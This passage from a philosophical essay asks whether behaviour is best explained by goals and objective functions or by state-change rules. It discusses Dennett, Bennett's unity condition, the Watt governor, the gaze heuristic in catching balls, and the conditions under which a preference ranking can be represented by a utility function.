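He then applies the criterion to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It consists of a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on, is on if exactly three are, and is off otherwise. An observer who applies this rule can predict everything perfectly. But one can build a general-purpose computer out of cells, and it could play chess. (William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about $10^{13}$ cells.) An observer who recognises the chess player can predict its next move by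 looking for a good one, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

That is a huge saving, but only part of it comes from goals. Dennett first redescribes the cells as the symbols and machine states of a computer, and only then describes the computer as trying to achieve checkmate. The first description is already a state-change rule, and it leaves out almost all the detail about the cells. So the fair comparison is between the goal of checkmate and the chess program. The goal still saves work, since an observer can often use it to predict an obvious recapture without running the program. But predictions based on the goal can be wrong when the program plays badly, whereas running the program would give the actual move.

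Dennett readily accepts this drawback. He imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown uses a complicated pattern that predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. Both get rich. Jones may get richer than Brown because his quicker calculations leave time for more bets. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real.

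But if both patterns are real, the criterion can't show that either is indispensable. It only requires a description to be more efficient than the full listing, and a goal and a state-change rule can both meet that standard for the same behaviour. To show that goals are necessary, Dennett would need to show that no description without goals does as well. He says in *True Believers* that certain patterns in human behaviour are describable only from the intentional stance, but *Real Patterns* gives no argument that they can't be described in another way. It grants that a more valuable general system of description is "not an impossibility", though Dennett offers to take bets against it.

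### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett tries to specify when only a goal can explain behaviour. Under his unity condition, a goal explanation is legitimate only if it unites a class of behaviour that no single mechanistic generalisation unites. If one mechanism covers the same behaviour as the goal, as with the thermostat, the mechanistic explanation takes precedence. The condition can be met to different degrees. A goal explanation is fully legitimate for a system that pursues something by thousands of different mechanisms, but only partly legitimate for one that uses a handful.

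To apply the condition, we need to know what a generalisation about goals looks like. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that an animal may be placed so that a certain action would bring it food, perhaps killing at one time and climbing at another. Bennett argues that the generalisation has to be that the animal does what it has information will bring it food, so the account includes something like belief from the start. No animal always does whatever would in fact bring it food. Bennett could decide to feed an animal if and only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession, and it would go hungry unless he somehow informed it of this arrangement.

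Bennett then distinguishes two ways of classifying what goes into an animal and two ways of classifying what comes out:

| | Classified by its intrinsic nature | Classified by what it indicates or achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Sensory kind, such as the smell of a particular chemical | Evidential kind, such as any sign that a leopard is near |
| Output | Motor kind, such as a particular use of particular muscles | Instrumental kind, such as any movement likely to get away from a leopard |

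A mechanistic generalisation connects one sensory kind to one motor kind, perhaps with a few adjustable settings such as direction, whereas a goal generalisation connects an evidential kind (stimuli that are evidence of the same thing) to an instrumental kind (actions that serve the same end).

A chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly might seem to want the fly and to think that this is how to get it. Bennett expects that people would respond "Oh, so that's all it was!" if they learned that one simple mechanism links the fly's nearness to the tongue's movement and the fly's position to the tongue's direction. He counts this response as evidence for the unity condition. By contrast, when an animal runs, digs and climbs for its food, the only thing the episodes have in common is that each time the animal had evidence that some movement would bring it food, and made that movement.

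Inputs must be classified by what the animal senses, not by what observers sense. To observers, a set of situations may share only evidence that some other animal is frightened. But if the animal under study detects the same smell in all of them, the inputs belong to a single sensory kind.

The unity condition also suggests experiments. Bennett imagines an animal that makes a particular movement whenever it meets a certain smell. The smell usually comes from leopards, and the movement usually leads to safety. To test whether the animal's goal is to avoid leopards, an experimenter can provide other evidence of leopards, or ensure that only a different movement leads to safety. The animal may need some trials to learn the new signs and escape routes. If it then avoids leopards in these conditions too, the goal generalisation holds where the mechanistic one fails or doesn't apply.

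The history-matching utility, which gives a system one point for following its own rule, could never pass such a test, because it covers exactly the same behaviour as the rule and so doesn't unify anything that the rule didn't already.

Bennett uses the same method to choose between goals. Suppose a monkey gives a warning cry when it sees a leopard, and the others climb trees. The monkey might want them to believe that there is a leopard, or it might only want them to climb. If it also cries when the others are already in the trees, wanting them to climb doesn't explain every cry. But Bennett points out that wanting them to be in a tree does, and the monkey could want that without any thought about their beliefs. To support the explanation that involves beliefs, an observer would need cases where the monkey cried even though the sensible response to a leopard was something other than being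 in a tree.

### Objections to the unity condition

Bennett reports an objection from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who took the condition to imply that an animal could no longer count as having goals once scientists discovered a mechanism. Bennett calls this a misunderstanding, because the condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, and discovering one only shows that the goal explanation was never legitimate.

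If this reply makes the legitimacy of goals depend on unknown facts about nervous systems, perhaps nobody is ever entitled to attribute them. Bennett thinks we can attribute goals confidently without knowing the details, because it is hard to believe that one mechanism produces so many kinds of movement in response to so many kinds of cue.

Another critic, the philosopher Christopher Peacocke (1981), in *Demonstrative thought and psychological explanation*, rejected the condition because it implies that a creature with only one way of catching flies has no genuine goal of catching them. Bennett replies that "one way" is ambiguous. If the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, he sees no strong intuition that it is pursuing a goal. If it makes one kind of movement in response to a wide variety of cues, it does look like a goal-seeker, but then it also satisfies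 the unity condition. (The remaining combination would be an animal that responded to a single unvarying cue with many different movements, each of which happened to bring food. Bennett says that this would be magic.)

These replies are good, but a system that uses one procedure for many tasks is a harder case for Bennett. A robot might keep a map of a building, update it after every sensor reading, and search through sequences of movements for one that ends at a charging point. It might open doors, climb stairs and go round obstacles, using a camera, a microphone and touch sensors. Its inputs would not all be of one sensory kind, nor its outputs all of one motor kind, so no mechanistic generalisation in Bennett's sense would cover them. But the robot's program is a single state-change rule that covers them all.

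Bennett is partly aware of this. He notes that an input often has no immediate effect on an animal but changes its "cognitive maps", and so affects how it responds to later inputs. Describing this with direct links between inputs and outputs would take an astronomical number of links, and he thinks the case for inner cognitive states is that they make those links unnecessary. But a state-change rule also has inner states, which a list of stimuli and responses lacks. The unity condition therefore favours goals over such a list, but it is much less clear that it favours them over a state-change rule with memory. Bennett could answer that the robot's program has to contain some test for whether a sequence ends at a charging point, and that this test is itself the goal.

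### Bennett's problem of coincidence

Even when a goal unites behaviour that nothing else unites, it may fail to explain that behaviour. Bennett gives the example of Joe, who, of the cities he knows, hates exactly those whose governments have a ward system. Joe has a separate reason for hating each of these forty or so cities, and it is a coincidence that they all have wards. The generalisation unites his hatreds but doesn't explain any of them, and it gives no reason to expect that he will hate the next city with wards he comes across.

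An animal could in principle be like Joe, with many mechanisms that all happen to get it food. Bennett holds that a genuine explanation must support predictions, which a coincidence cannot do. In 1993, he admitted that he had overlooked this in his 1976 book, where he had not ruled out that the generalisations about goals were accidental.

The mechanisms must be there because they get food, and a common cause alone is not enough. If one freak mutation had produced them all, seeing some at work would still be no evidence that the animal had others. Bennett finds two processes that could meet this requirement. Evolution keeps mechanisms that helped an animal's ancestors to eat, and learning keeps those that have helped the animal itself. Either alone would be enough, although he doubts that any complex animal has evolved without being able to learn.

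This leads to predictions. Suppose observers have seen an animal run, swim and climb to get food, but never dig, and it now finds food that it can reach only by digging. If the animal's repertoire came from selection or learning, its earlier behaviour is some evidence that it will dig, and the observers can predict this without knowing anything about its nerves. The Martians in Dennett's stock order example gained no comparable prediction.

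Observers who never used goals could not predict the digging unless they knew how the animal works. Someone who had traced the mechanism for digging could predict it, and Bennett accepts that each separate episode has a deeper chemical explanation. But this person would have no reason to expect digging on the basis of running and swimming. Selection and learning supply that reason, and a state-change rule could describe both selection in a population and learning in an individual.

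### Predicting from later events

Bennett's examples are all animals. McGregor and Chrisley instead try to derive something like goals and beliefs from ordinary physical reasoning about an unfamiliar object. They imagine an "ultra-scientist" who can reason about physical behaviour but has no concept of an agent. Psychologists test children's grasp of belief with a doll called Sally, who puts a marble in one box and leaves. Another doll then moves the marble to a second box, and the children have to say where Sally will look for it. The ultra-scientist could not attempt this test, because she wouldn't understand what "look for" means.

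In the thought experiment, a machine releases a ball at the top of a rugged surface. Within five seconds, the ball drops out of one of two chutes ten centimetres apart. A small blob always starts from the same place on the floor below. A scientist cannot see the blob's path. She learns only which chute the ball came through and when, where the blob ended up, and its greatest speed. After many trials, she finds that the blob is directly under the chute the ball came through within five seconds over 90 per cent of the time, and that it never exceeds a certain speed.

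She now wants to predict which half of the floor the blob will be on after three seconds. Suppose it can move at most two centimetres per second, and the line dividing the floor is five centimetres from each chute. If the blob will be under the left chute at five seconds, then at three seconds it must be within four centimetres of that chute, and so on the left half of the floor. McGregor and Chrisley call this temporal interpolation. The scientist has inferred an event from what came before it, what she expects to come after it, and a limit on what can happen in between.

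Her expectation about the later event comes from earlier trials. McGregor and Chrisley also give a version with probabilities. Half the releases have settings that should send the ball left, and such settings work 99 per cent of the time. The blob ends up under the same chute as the ball 90 per cent of the time, and can't end up on the left if it travels right. How likely is the blob to travel left when the settings should send the ball left? It can travel right only if it misses the ball, which has probability 0.1, or if the settings fail, to which they assign a probability of at most 0.01. So

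$$P(\text{blob left} \mid \text{settings left}) \;\ge\; \frac{0.5 - 0.11}{0.5} = 0.78.$$

(The settings for "left" occur in only half the releases, so the 0.01 could be 0.005, which raises the bound to 0.79.) The calculation uses no information about how the blob works.

The scientist could also reason forwards. Because the release settings determine where the ball goes, she could list the settings after which the blob ends up on the left. But the surface is rugged, so this list would have no visible order, whereas "the blob ends up under the ball" is short. McGregor and Chrisley accept that this advantage depends on the surface. If the ball went left whenever it was released to the left, the forward description would be just as easy, and the scientist would not need to mention where the ball ends up.

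So far the scientist can attribute only something like a goal to the blob. For all she knows, a force similar to magnetism draws it to the ball. To introduce something like a belief, McGregor and Chrisley enclose the surface in a lead-lined box hung from cables in a vacuum. The front of the box is open when the ball is released and closes soon afterwards. The scientist then switches on a magnetic field inside the box, which diverts a ball heading for the left chute into the right one.

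The scientist should predict that after three seconds the blob will be on the left, even though the ball is going to come out on the right. Causes act locally, so the field can affect the blob only through something that travels from the box to the blob, and the lead and the vacuum almost certainly prevent this. The blob's movement depends on its internal state and on what reaches it from outside, and as long as the ball is in the box, both are the same as they would be without the field. If she reasoned as before, she would instead predict that the blob goes right, because it usually ends up where the ball does.

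To make this prediction, she has to consider a normal trial instead of the actual one. She asks what the blob would do in a normal trial, where its movement would take it to the ball, and predicts that it will do the same now. If we call the normal trial the blob's belief and being under the ball its goal, we get the familiar folk-psychological principle that a system does what would achieve its goal if its beliefs were true. Bennett included information in the account because no animal does everything that would bring it food. A similar element is needed here because the blob can't get information about the magnetic field.

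This ingenious argument makes beliefs necessary only for someone who is already predicting from outcomes. The release settings are the same with or without the field, so the list of settings still correctly implies that the blob will go left. Predicting from outcomes is a shortcut that needs beliefs to correct it in unusual conditions, while the longer method of using the list works without them. The argument also assumes that the blob's internal state and inputs determine its movement, which is the basic assumption behind a state-change rule.

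McGregor and Chrisley's conclusion includes this limitation, since one of their conditions is that inference from the later outcome is the most practical way to predict the system. A scientist who doesn't know the blob's mechanism and can't manage the list needs goals and beliefs to make the prediction. A scientist who knew the mechanism or could manage the list would lose only a convenient summary by giving them up. McGregor and Chrisley present their conditions as sufficient but not necessary, and they decline to say whether the blob itself has beliefs or goals.

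The goal might also let the scientist predict what the blob will do at release settings she has never tried, which the list does not cover. She could calculate where the ball will go and expect the blob to go there too. She would be right only if the blob's past successes were not a coincidence, which is Bennett's problem again.

### Goals without numbers

None of these arguments uses a numerical objective function. It only matters whether the broker orders the shares, the animal eats, or the blob is under the ball. A theorist could score success as 1 and failure as 0, but the arguments don't require this. Dennett's chess player comes closest to requiring numbers, because an observer has to evaluate its possible moves, but the observer only needs to rank them.

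These arguments also leave out cases in which a list of goals would not be enough. Bennett assumes an animal that never has two desires it can't satisfy together. McGregor and Chrisley replace desires with specific outcome events to keep their argument simple. Suppose a hungry animal finds food and smells a leopard beside the food. The goals of eating and avoiding leopards do not determine what the animal will do. If the leopard is certainly there, adding which goal comes first is enough. If the smell is faint, the prediction may depend on how large a risk of meeting a leopard the animal will accept for a meal, which a ranking of the two goals doesn't include.

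## The case that state-change rules are enough

Defenders of state-change rules think that describing the steps that produce a system's behaviour is enough to explain it, whether the system is McGregor and Chrisley's blob, an animal, a person or a firm. If the steps usually end in food or profit, an objective function can summarise that result but plays no part in producing it.

### Simon's two kinds of rationality

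In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon distinguished two meanings of "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits given goals under given conditions. His example is the cheapest diet that meets fixed requirements for protein, vitamins, minerals and calories. An economist who knows the requirements and the prices can calculate this diet without knowing anything about the person who will eat it. Behaviour is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, so we have to know how the person reached the decision to judge it.

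Economists traditionally assumed that firms aim at maximum profit and choose the right means to achieve it. Simon observed that this meant they did not need psychology, but he thought it worked only in very simple situations. Anyone can predict which coin people will take if offered a quarter or a dime. In chess, neither people nor computers can calculate the best move in most positions, so we can predict little by assuming that a player will make it. Studies found that expert players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before moving. They recognise familiar patterns of pieces, look at a few promising moves, and stop when they find one that is good enough. Simon concluded that to predict behaviour in complex situations, we need to know what information people have, how they represent it and what algorithms they can use.

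Sometimes an agent's goal and situation don't determine its choice, even in principle. If two firms supply a market, the most profitable output for each depends on the output of the other. The nineteenth-century economist Cournot resolved this by assuming that each firm observes its rival's output and treats it as fixed. This is an assumption about how firms decide, and Simon points out that the alternatives to Cournot's theory rely on such assumptions too.

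Simon claimed that a goal and a situation are not enough to explain what people do. He did not reject goals, since he studied procedures for winning at chess and running factories, and deliberation has to be appropriate to some purpose.

### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder took a more radical position in 1995, using the device that regulates the speed of steam engines. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, describes the device and its role in van Gelder's argument. An engine that drives several looms slows down when someone connects another loom, unless it gets more steam. A worker could measure the speed, calculate a correction and turn the valve. The Watt governor does the job without measuring and calculating as separate steps. It has a spindle that turns in proportion to the engine's speed $\omega$. As the spindle speeds up, two hinged arms with heavy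 balls swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms reduces the flow of steam. Two equations describe the whole process:

$$\theta'' = (n\omega)^2 \cos\theta \sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\,\theta'$$

$$I\omega' = P_1(\theta) - P$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, $l$ is their length, $g$ is gravity, and $n$, $r$ and $I$ are constants for the gearing, friction and inertia. $P_1$ is the turning force from the steam, and this force falls as the arms rise. $P$ is the opposing force from the load. Adding a loom makes $P$ larger than $P_1$, so the engine slows, the arms drop and more steam enters until the two forces are equal again. Van Gelder argued that the governor does not represent the engine's speed, and that cognition might also work without representations.

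Together the two equations determine the speed at which the engine settles, although neither contains a target speed. When nothing is changing, the first equation gives $\cos\theta = g/(l n^2\omega^2)$. A heavier load needs more steam, so the arms must settle lower, which makes $\cos\theta$ larger and the speed lower. If the arms settle at 40 degrees instead of 45, for example, the engine runs about 4 per cent slower.

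Weinberger uses this to correct the usual description of the governor as a device that keeps speed constant. The governor could not work if the speed stayed constant, because the valve opens further only when the arms drop, and the arms drop only when the engine slows. Weinberger thinks we understand the governor better if we see it as matching the supply of steam to the load. Engineers have had the right equations for about 150 years, but writers still describe the goal incorrectly. This favours state-change rules, since someone who predicted the speed from the supposed goal would get it slightly wrong.

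But Weinberger also thinks that the equations, as usually presented, obscure the relation between load and steam. Someone can know every step and still have to work out their overall result. That result need not be a goal. In a bathtub with the tap on and the drain open, the water rises or falls until the outflow equals the inflow (if the tub neither overflows nor empties). The tub matches outflow to inflow much as the governor matches steam to load, but few people would say the tub has a goal.

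Philosophers also disagree about how such equations explain behaviour. Zednik (2011) describes a debate in which one side holds that they do so by bringing behaviour under a general law, rather than by describing a mechanism. The governor's equations seem to do both, since their variables are the states of its parts. A theorist can still redescribe the governor as a system that performs Bayesian inference. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri and colleagues, 2020) does this, and treats the framework as a useful mathematical tool.

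### How a fielder catches a ball

A baseball fielder running to catch a high ball is closer to the cases that defenders of goals have in mind. In *Embodied Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (2021) quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins as writing that such a player "behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations". *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* (2013) describes a theory that takes this almost literally, in which fielders perceive the ball's initial speed, direction and angle, simulate its flight internally, and run to where it will land.

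Gigerenzer thinks fielders instead use a "gaze heuristic", which needs none of these quantities. When the ball is already high, a fielder watches it and adjusts running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. Earlier in the flight, the fielder adjusts speed so that the ball's image rises at a constant rate.

Seville Chapman first proposed a rule of the second kind, and some simple mathematics shows why it works. Ignore air resistance and the fielder's height, and suppose that the ball is in the air for a time $T$ and moves horizontally at speed $v$. At time $t$ its height is $\tfrac{g}{2}\,t\,(T-t)$. If the fielder is standing where the ball will land, its horizontal distance from the fielder is $v(T-t)$. The tangent of the angle of gaze $\gamma$ is the height divided by the distance:

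$$\tan\gamma = \frac{\tfrac{g}{2}\,t\,(T-t)}{v\,(T-t)} = \frac{g}{2v}\,t.$$

The remaining time cancels, so the tangent rises at a constant rate. From anywhere else on the line of flight it does not. These are the values for a ball that is in the air for four seconds and travels at 15 metres per second horizontally:

| Where the fielder stands | Tangent after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
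| Where the ball will land | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 10 metres too far back | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 10 metres too far forward | 0.42 | 0.98 | 2.94 |

If the fielder is too far back, the image's rise slows, and the fielder should run forwards. If the fielder is too far forward, the rise speeds up, and the fielder should run back. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* sets out these three cases as a control law. The law is a state-change rule with a small memory, because the fielder has to compare how fast the image is rising now with how fast it was rising a moment ago.

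### What the experiments found

The two theories make different predictions. Fielders who calculated the landing point could run straight there at full speed and wait for the ball. According to Gigerenzer, experiments have found that fielders instead adjust their speed to the angle, sometimes run in a slight arc, and catch the ball while still running. They are also poor at judging where the ball will land. The theories even attribute different goals to the fielder, reaching a place in one and meeting the ball in the other.

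The rule doesn't explain everything fielders do. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) call it the dominant account of how people run for balls hit straight towards them, but they found that people don't use it to judge whether they can catch a ball.

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) pose a more serious challenge in *The predictive outfielder*. They asked people wearing headsets to run for virtual footballs and analysed the results of eleven participants, each of whom faced 900 balls. Simulated gravity was normal, 10 per cent weaker or 10 per cent stronger. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and participants pressed a button when they thought it had returned to eye height.

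Changing gravity altered the participants' paths in ways that the angle-based rule could not reproduce, even with more adjustable parameters. A model that combined the visual angles with an estimate of gravity did better. In the best-fitting version, this estimate gave 19 per cent of the weight to normal gravity and 81 per cent to the simulated gravity. Under normal gravity the two models predict almost the same paths, so earlier studies could easily have missed the difference. However, the researchers told participants to go where they thought the ball would land, which may have encouraged them to predict the landing point.

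The experiment's result is evidence against the gaze heuristic, but not against state-change rules. The rival model is also a state-change rule, because it continually updates its estimates from what the fielder sees and changes the fielder's speed accordingly. The objective of reaching the ball fits both of the processes that the experiment compared.

### Adaptation executors

Hawks also use a version of the gaze heuristic. Cameras mounted on hawks' heads have confirmed that when a duck changes course, the hawk turns to keep the angle between them constant. Gigerenzer thinks the heuristic evolved for hunting and escaping, and that people later applied it to ball games.

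Fielders therefore use an evolved response in a situation that did not shape it. The slogan that people are "adaptation executors" generalises this idea, and the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides contrasted executing adaptations with maximising fitness. Natural selection kept responses that helped our ancestors to reproduce, and we inherit those responses rather than a general aim of reproducing. A taste for sugar helped when sugar was scarce, and people still have it when sugar is cheap and makes them ill. People also enjoy sex while using contraception, which would make little sense if they were trying to have as many children as possible.

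Such examples are good evidence that people don't maximise fitness, but much weaker evidence that they don't maximise utility, because a utility function can include sweetness and sex. Since some utility function fits any deterministic behaviour, the broader slogan has to be about which description is better. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* interprets it this way and suggests that even the simplest utility function for a human is probably not much simpler than a list of adaptations, but it doesn't measure this.

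Habits that people learn from each other can also conflict with their goals. In *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, Grüne-Yanoff (2008) discusses villages in southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The share of mothers who never breastfed varied by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and infant deaths varied with it. Villagers could have noticed the difference in deaths, but they kept to the local custom. Grüne-Yanoff argues that most mothers simply did what they believed other mothers did. This explanation refers to beliefs and intentions, but it doesn't present the mothers as choosing the best means to an end. So a state-change rule can include mental states, and someone who rejects objective functions can still use psychological explanations.

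### Errors, delays and the order of search

The best argument for studying the process is that it explains details which an objective leaves out. Simon gives the example of people who try to guess the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70 per cent X and 30 per cent O, and who earn a reward for each correct guess. Always guessing X would be right 70 per cent of the time. People instead look for a pattern, and end up guessing X about as often as it appears. They are then right with probability

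$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58.$$

People score 58 per cent, as expected if they are searching for patterns, rather than the 70 per cent expected if their goal is to guess correctly.

Grüne-Yanoff describes a similar error in reasoning. Participants see four cards marked A, B, 2 and 3, and choose which to turn over to test the claim that any card with an A has an even number on the back. Most choose only the A. They should also turn over the 3, because an A on the back would refute the claim. Their choice makes sense if they infer from "A" to "even number" but do not reason backwards from "not an even number" to "not A".

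In the virtual-reality study, participants overestimated how long the ball would take to land when gravity was stronger than normal, as we would expect if they partly assumed normal gravity. *Paradoxical popups* (2008) uses the optical rule to explain why some high balls are hard to catch. Chapman's calculation assumes a parabolic path, but air resistance and spin make a real ball deviate from a parabola, so a fielder who follows the rule can start running the wrong way.

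Whether a predator catches its prey also depends on how quickly it can adjust its movements, which the goal of catching prey does not specify. Gigerenzer reports that birds of prey can adjust to what they see about 200 times per second, and humans about 10 times. An animal that changes direction faster than its pursuer can adjust may escape, even if the pursuer follows the right rule.

A defender of objective functions can add the missing details as penalties or constraints. The chess player maximises the chance of winning minus a penalty for thinking, and the hawk maximises its catch subject to a limited rate of adjustment. Simon accepts that this is formally possible, but replies that the problem has changed from finding the best solution to finding a workable procedure. Nobody could derive the figure of 200 adjustments per second from the goal, either, so a theorist who adds it is using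 information about the hawk's internal workings. The argument from detail therefore succeeds against explanations that use only a goal and a situation, but is less effective against those that also include facts about the process.

### Why this rule and not another

Suppose a fielder ran forwards because the image of the ball was slowing down. We can still ask why fielders have this rule instead of the opposite one, which would be just as simple. The obvious answer is that this rule gets them to the ball. Defenders of goal-based explanations can say that the rule explains why the fielder ran forwards, but that we have to mention what the rule achieves to explain why fielders have it.

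Gigerenzer agrees with much of this, because he judges a heuristic by how well it attains a goal in a given environment. He explains that hawks keep the angle constant because this intercepts the duck faster than flying straight at it, which leads to a wavering chase from behind.

The Royal Air Force deliberately chose a rule of this kind. At the start of the Second World War, its controllers used radar to direct fighters towards enemy aircraft, but they couldn't reach the required interception rate of 90 per cent, even with special calculating devices. A commander then showed that he could reach it by eye, and the air force turned his method into a constant-angle rule and taught it to the controllers. The steps of the rule explain each instruction to a pilot, but we have to mention the interceptions to explain why the controllers used the rule.

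An objective might also explain why there are several rules. *Computational elements of natural vision* (2025) notes that researchers have described catching with several heuristics, and discusses why these arise and how people switch between them. It describes a model that treats catching as an optimal control problem under uncertainty. If one objective produces each rule in the conditions where people use it, that objective connects facts that a list of rules leaves separate.

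However, most of these explanations need much less than an objective function. The air force adopted a method that met its target and worked better than its existing one, without anyone having to show that it was the best possible method.

### Selection, learning and random shoppers

Defenders of state-change rules can reply that a rule's origin is also a step-by-step process. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of hawks inherit the constant-angle rule and the rest fly straight at their prey. If they leave on average $w_A$ and $w_B$ surviving offspring respectively, then the fraction in the next generation is

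$$q' = \frac{q\,w_A}{q\,w_A + (1-q)\,w_B}.$$

If the constant-angle hawks leave 10 per cent more offspring, they grow from 1 per cent of the population to a majority in 49 generations. Nothing in this process compares the hawks with an ideal hunter. What the rule achieves enters the formula through $w_A$, which is larger because these hawks catch more prey. Those catches have already happened, so they act as a cause of the hawks' spread and not as an aim.

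State-change rules can also explain learning. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) classify systems by their rules instead of their goals. Some systems have no memory, some have memory but a fixed rule, and some have rules that change with the system's past activity. They propose that only systems whose rules change can be agents. But a theorist can always include the changeable part of a rule in the system's state. If a fielder's habits change with practice, for example, the state can include those habits, and a fixed rule can describe how the whole state changes. Learning may be important for agency even though a fixed rule can describe it.

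The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that a market can look rational even if the people in it are not. He started from the fact that a household with a fixed budget can afford less of a good when its price rises. In a simple version from Peck (2006), each household has income $I$ and spends a random share $\alpha$ of it on a good with price $p$, so it buys $\alpha I/p$. If all shares from 0 to 1 are equally likely, average demand is $I/(2p)$. With an income of 100 dollars, households buy 25 units on average at a price of 2 dollars, and 12.5 units at 4 dollars.

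On average, the random households buy exactly as much as a household that maximises a standard utility function and always spends half its income on the good, yet none of them maximises anything. If each household randomly draws a new share of income to spend on the good after its price doubles, a quarter of them will buy more than before. Becker wrote, in a passage quoted on the website Fresh Economic Thinking, that the principle behind falling demand covers "a wide class of irrational behavior as well".

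Becker wanted to defend standard economics from the complaint that its assumptions were unrealistic. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) instead argues that if the market result doesn't depend on whether people maximise utility, it gives us no reason to assume that they do. The essay attributes the result to institutions, such as the rule that consumers can't spend more than their budgets.

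Random behaviour has limits as an explanation. In a 1962 reply, summarised by the economics website Econlib, Israel Kirzner argued that not everyone in a market can take prices as given, so at least some people have to act purposefully. In 1993, Gode and Sunder simulated auctions in which computer traders made random offers, restricted only so that they could not trade at a loss. The traders achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, which suggests that prices can form without purposeful traders. But *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeated the simulation and found that the result depends crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about the auction rules.

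Becker's example of households also doesn't explain how a rule comes to suit its task. Their average demand falls because of arithmetic, and no process has selected them for shopping sensibly. His argument about producers is more relevant. Firms that keep losing money eventually close, whatever their owners intended, so the surviving firms tend to have profitable methods. Like the hawk example, this argument uses the effects of certain rules to explain why they are common, without assuming that anyone intended those effects.

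### Explaining actions and explaining rules

The two sides are mostly explaining different things. The slowing image explains why the fielder runs forwards now, and past success at catching explains why fielders have a rule that makes them do so. A biologist can consistently accept both kinds of explanation for a hawk's behaviour. Selection and learning do proceed step by step, as defenders of state-change rules say, but defenders of goals are right that an account of those steps must include what the rule achieved. Otherwise it won't explain why this rule spread and others did not.

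This doesn't give the hawk an objective function. Past catches can explain its rule even if the rule is far from the best possible and nothing in the hawk represents a catch. A system can also have an effect without having its rule because of that effect. The bathtub and the governor both match one flow to another, but people built the governor to control engines, while the bathtub's matching is a by-product of how water drains.

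An objective can also be one of the steps in a decision procedure. Simon and his colleagues designed a procedure for deciding how much a factory should produce in each period. It approximates the costs with a quadratic function and finds the production levels that minimise that function. Because the function is only an approximation, the decisions may not be the best available. But if a manager uses this procedure, the cost function is part of the reason for each decision, and a description of the manager's reasoning would be incomplete without it. The equations of the governor and the rule for catching a ball contain no such function.

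## The case for goals without a function to maximise

Few people have anything like the factory manager's cost function in mind when they act, but we still explain what they do by their goals. Peters (2019), in *Teleology and mentalizing in the explanation of action*, describes a woman who arrives late at the station, sees that her train to work is about to leave, and starts running towards it. Almost anyone would say that she is running because she wants to catch the train. This explains her action by a goal, without assigning a number to anything or implying that running is the best thing she could do.

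The essay *Reasoning about agents* defends goal-based explanations in the social sciences. It assumes only that people have purposes, find out what they could do, compare the options and choose. Comparing options doesn't require utilities, because a person need only judge that one option serves their purposes better than another. If this is right, explanations of agents must mention goals, reasons or choices, but they don't need an objective function.

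### From a ranking to a function

Even the choice-theoretic format, with its options, ranking and principle of selection, does not need numbers. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates the format with a person who knows all the relevant facts and ranks several foods. Constraints rule out bread, and the person chooses the highest-ranked of the other foods.

But if the ranking is orderly enough, a theorist can always turn it into a function. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever $x$ is at least as good as $y$ and $y$ is at least as good as $z$, $x$ is at least as good as $z$. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* gives the basic theorem. For finitely many options, a ranking is complete and transitive if and only if there is a utility function $U$ such that

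$$x \succeq y \iff U(x) \ge U(y),$$

where $x \succeq y$ means that $x$ is at least as good as $y$.

We can find such a function by counting. Let $U(x)$ be the number of options, including $x$ itself, that $x$ is at least as good as. If $x$ is at least as good as $y$, then by transitivity $x$ is also at least as good as everything counted in $U(y)$, so $U(x) \geq U(y)$. If $x$ is not at least as good as $y$, then by completeness $y$ is better than $x$. In that case $U(y)$ counts everything that $U(x)$ counts, plus $y$ itself, so $U(y) > U(x)$. Conversely, any preferences that such a function represents must be complete and transitive, because the ordering of numbers is.

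Suppose a traveller prefers the train to the bus and the bus to walking. Counting gives the first row of numbers below, but the second row represents the same ranking:

| | Train | Bus | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting function | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Another function | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Both functions predict that the traveller will take the train if it is running, and the bus if the trains are on strike. The ranking alone predicts this too, so the numbers add nothing to the prediction. The second function implies that the bus is almost as good as the train, but no choice among these three options could confirm or refute that. Any function that puts the options in the right order works equally well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls such numbers "just a convenient tool". The traveller does maximise a function, but only because the ranking can be written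 as one.

With infinitely many options, a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function that represents it. The economist Gérard Debreu gave an example in 1954. A similar case is a person choosing a house who puts fire safety before any amount of comfort. If risk and comfort both vary continuously, each level of risk needs its own range of utilities, and these ranges can't overlap. Each range must therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more levels of risk than fractions, so no function can represent the ranking. The person can still choose between any two houses, and we can explain the choice by the ranking.

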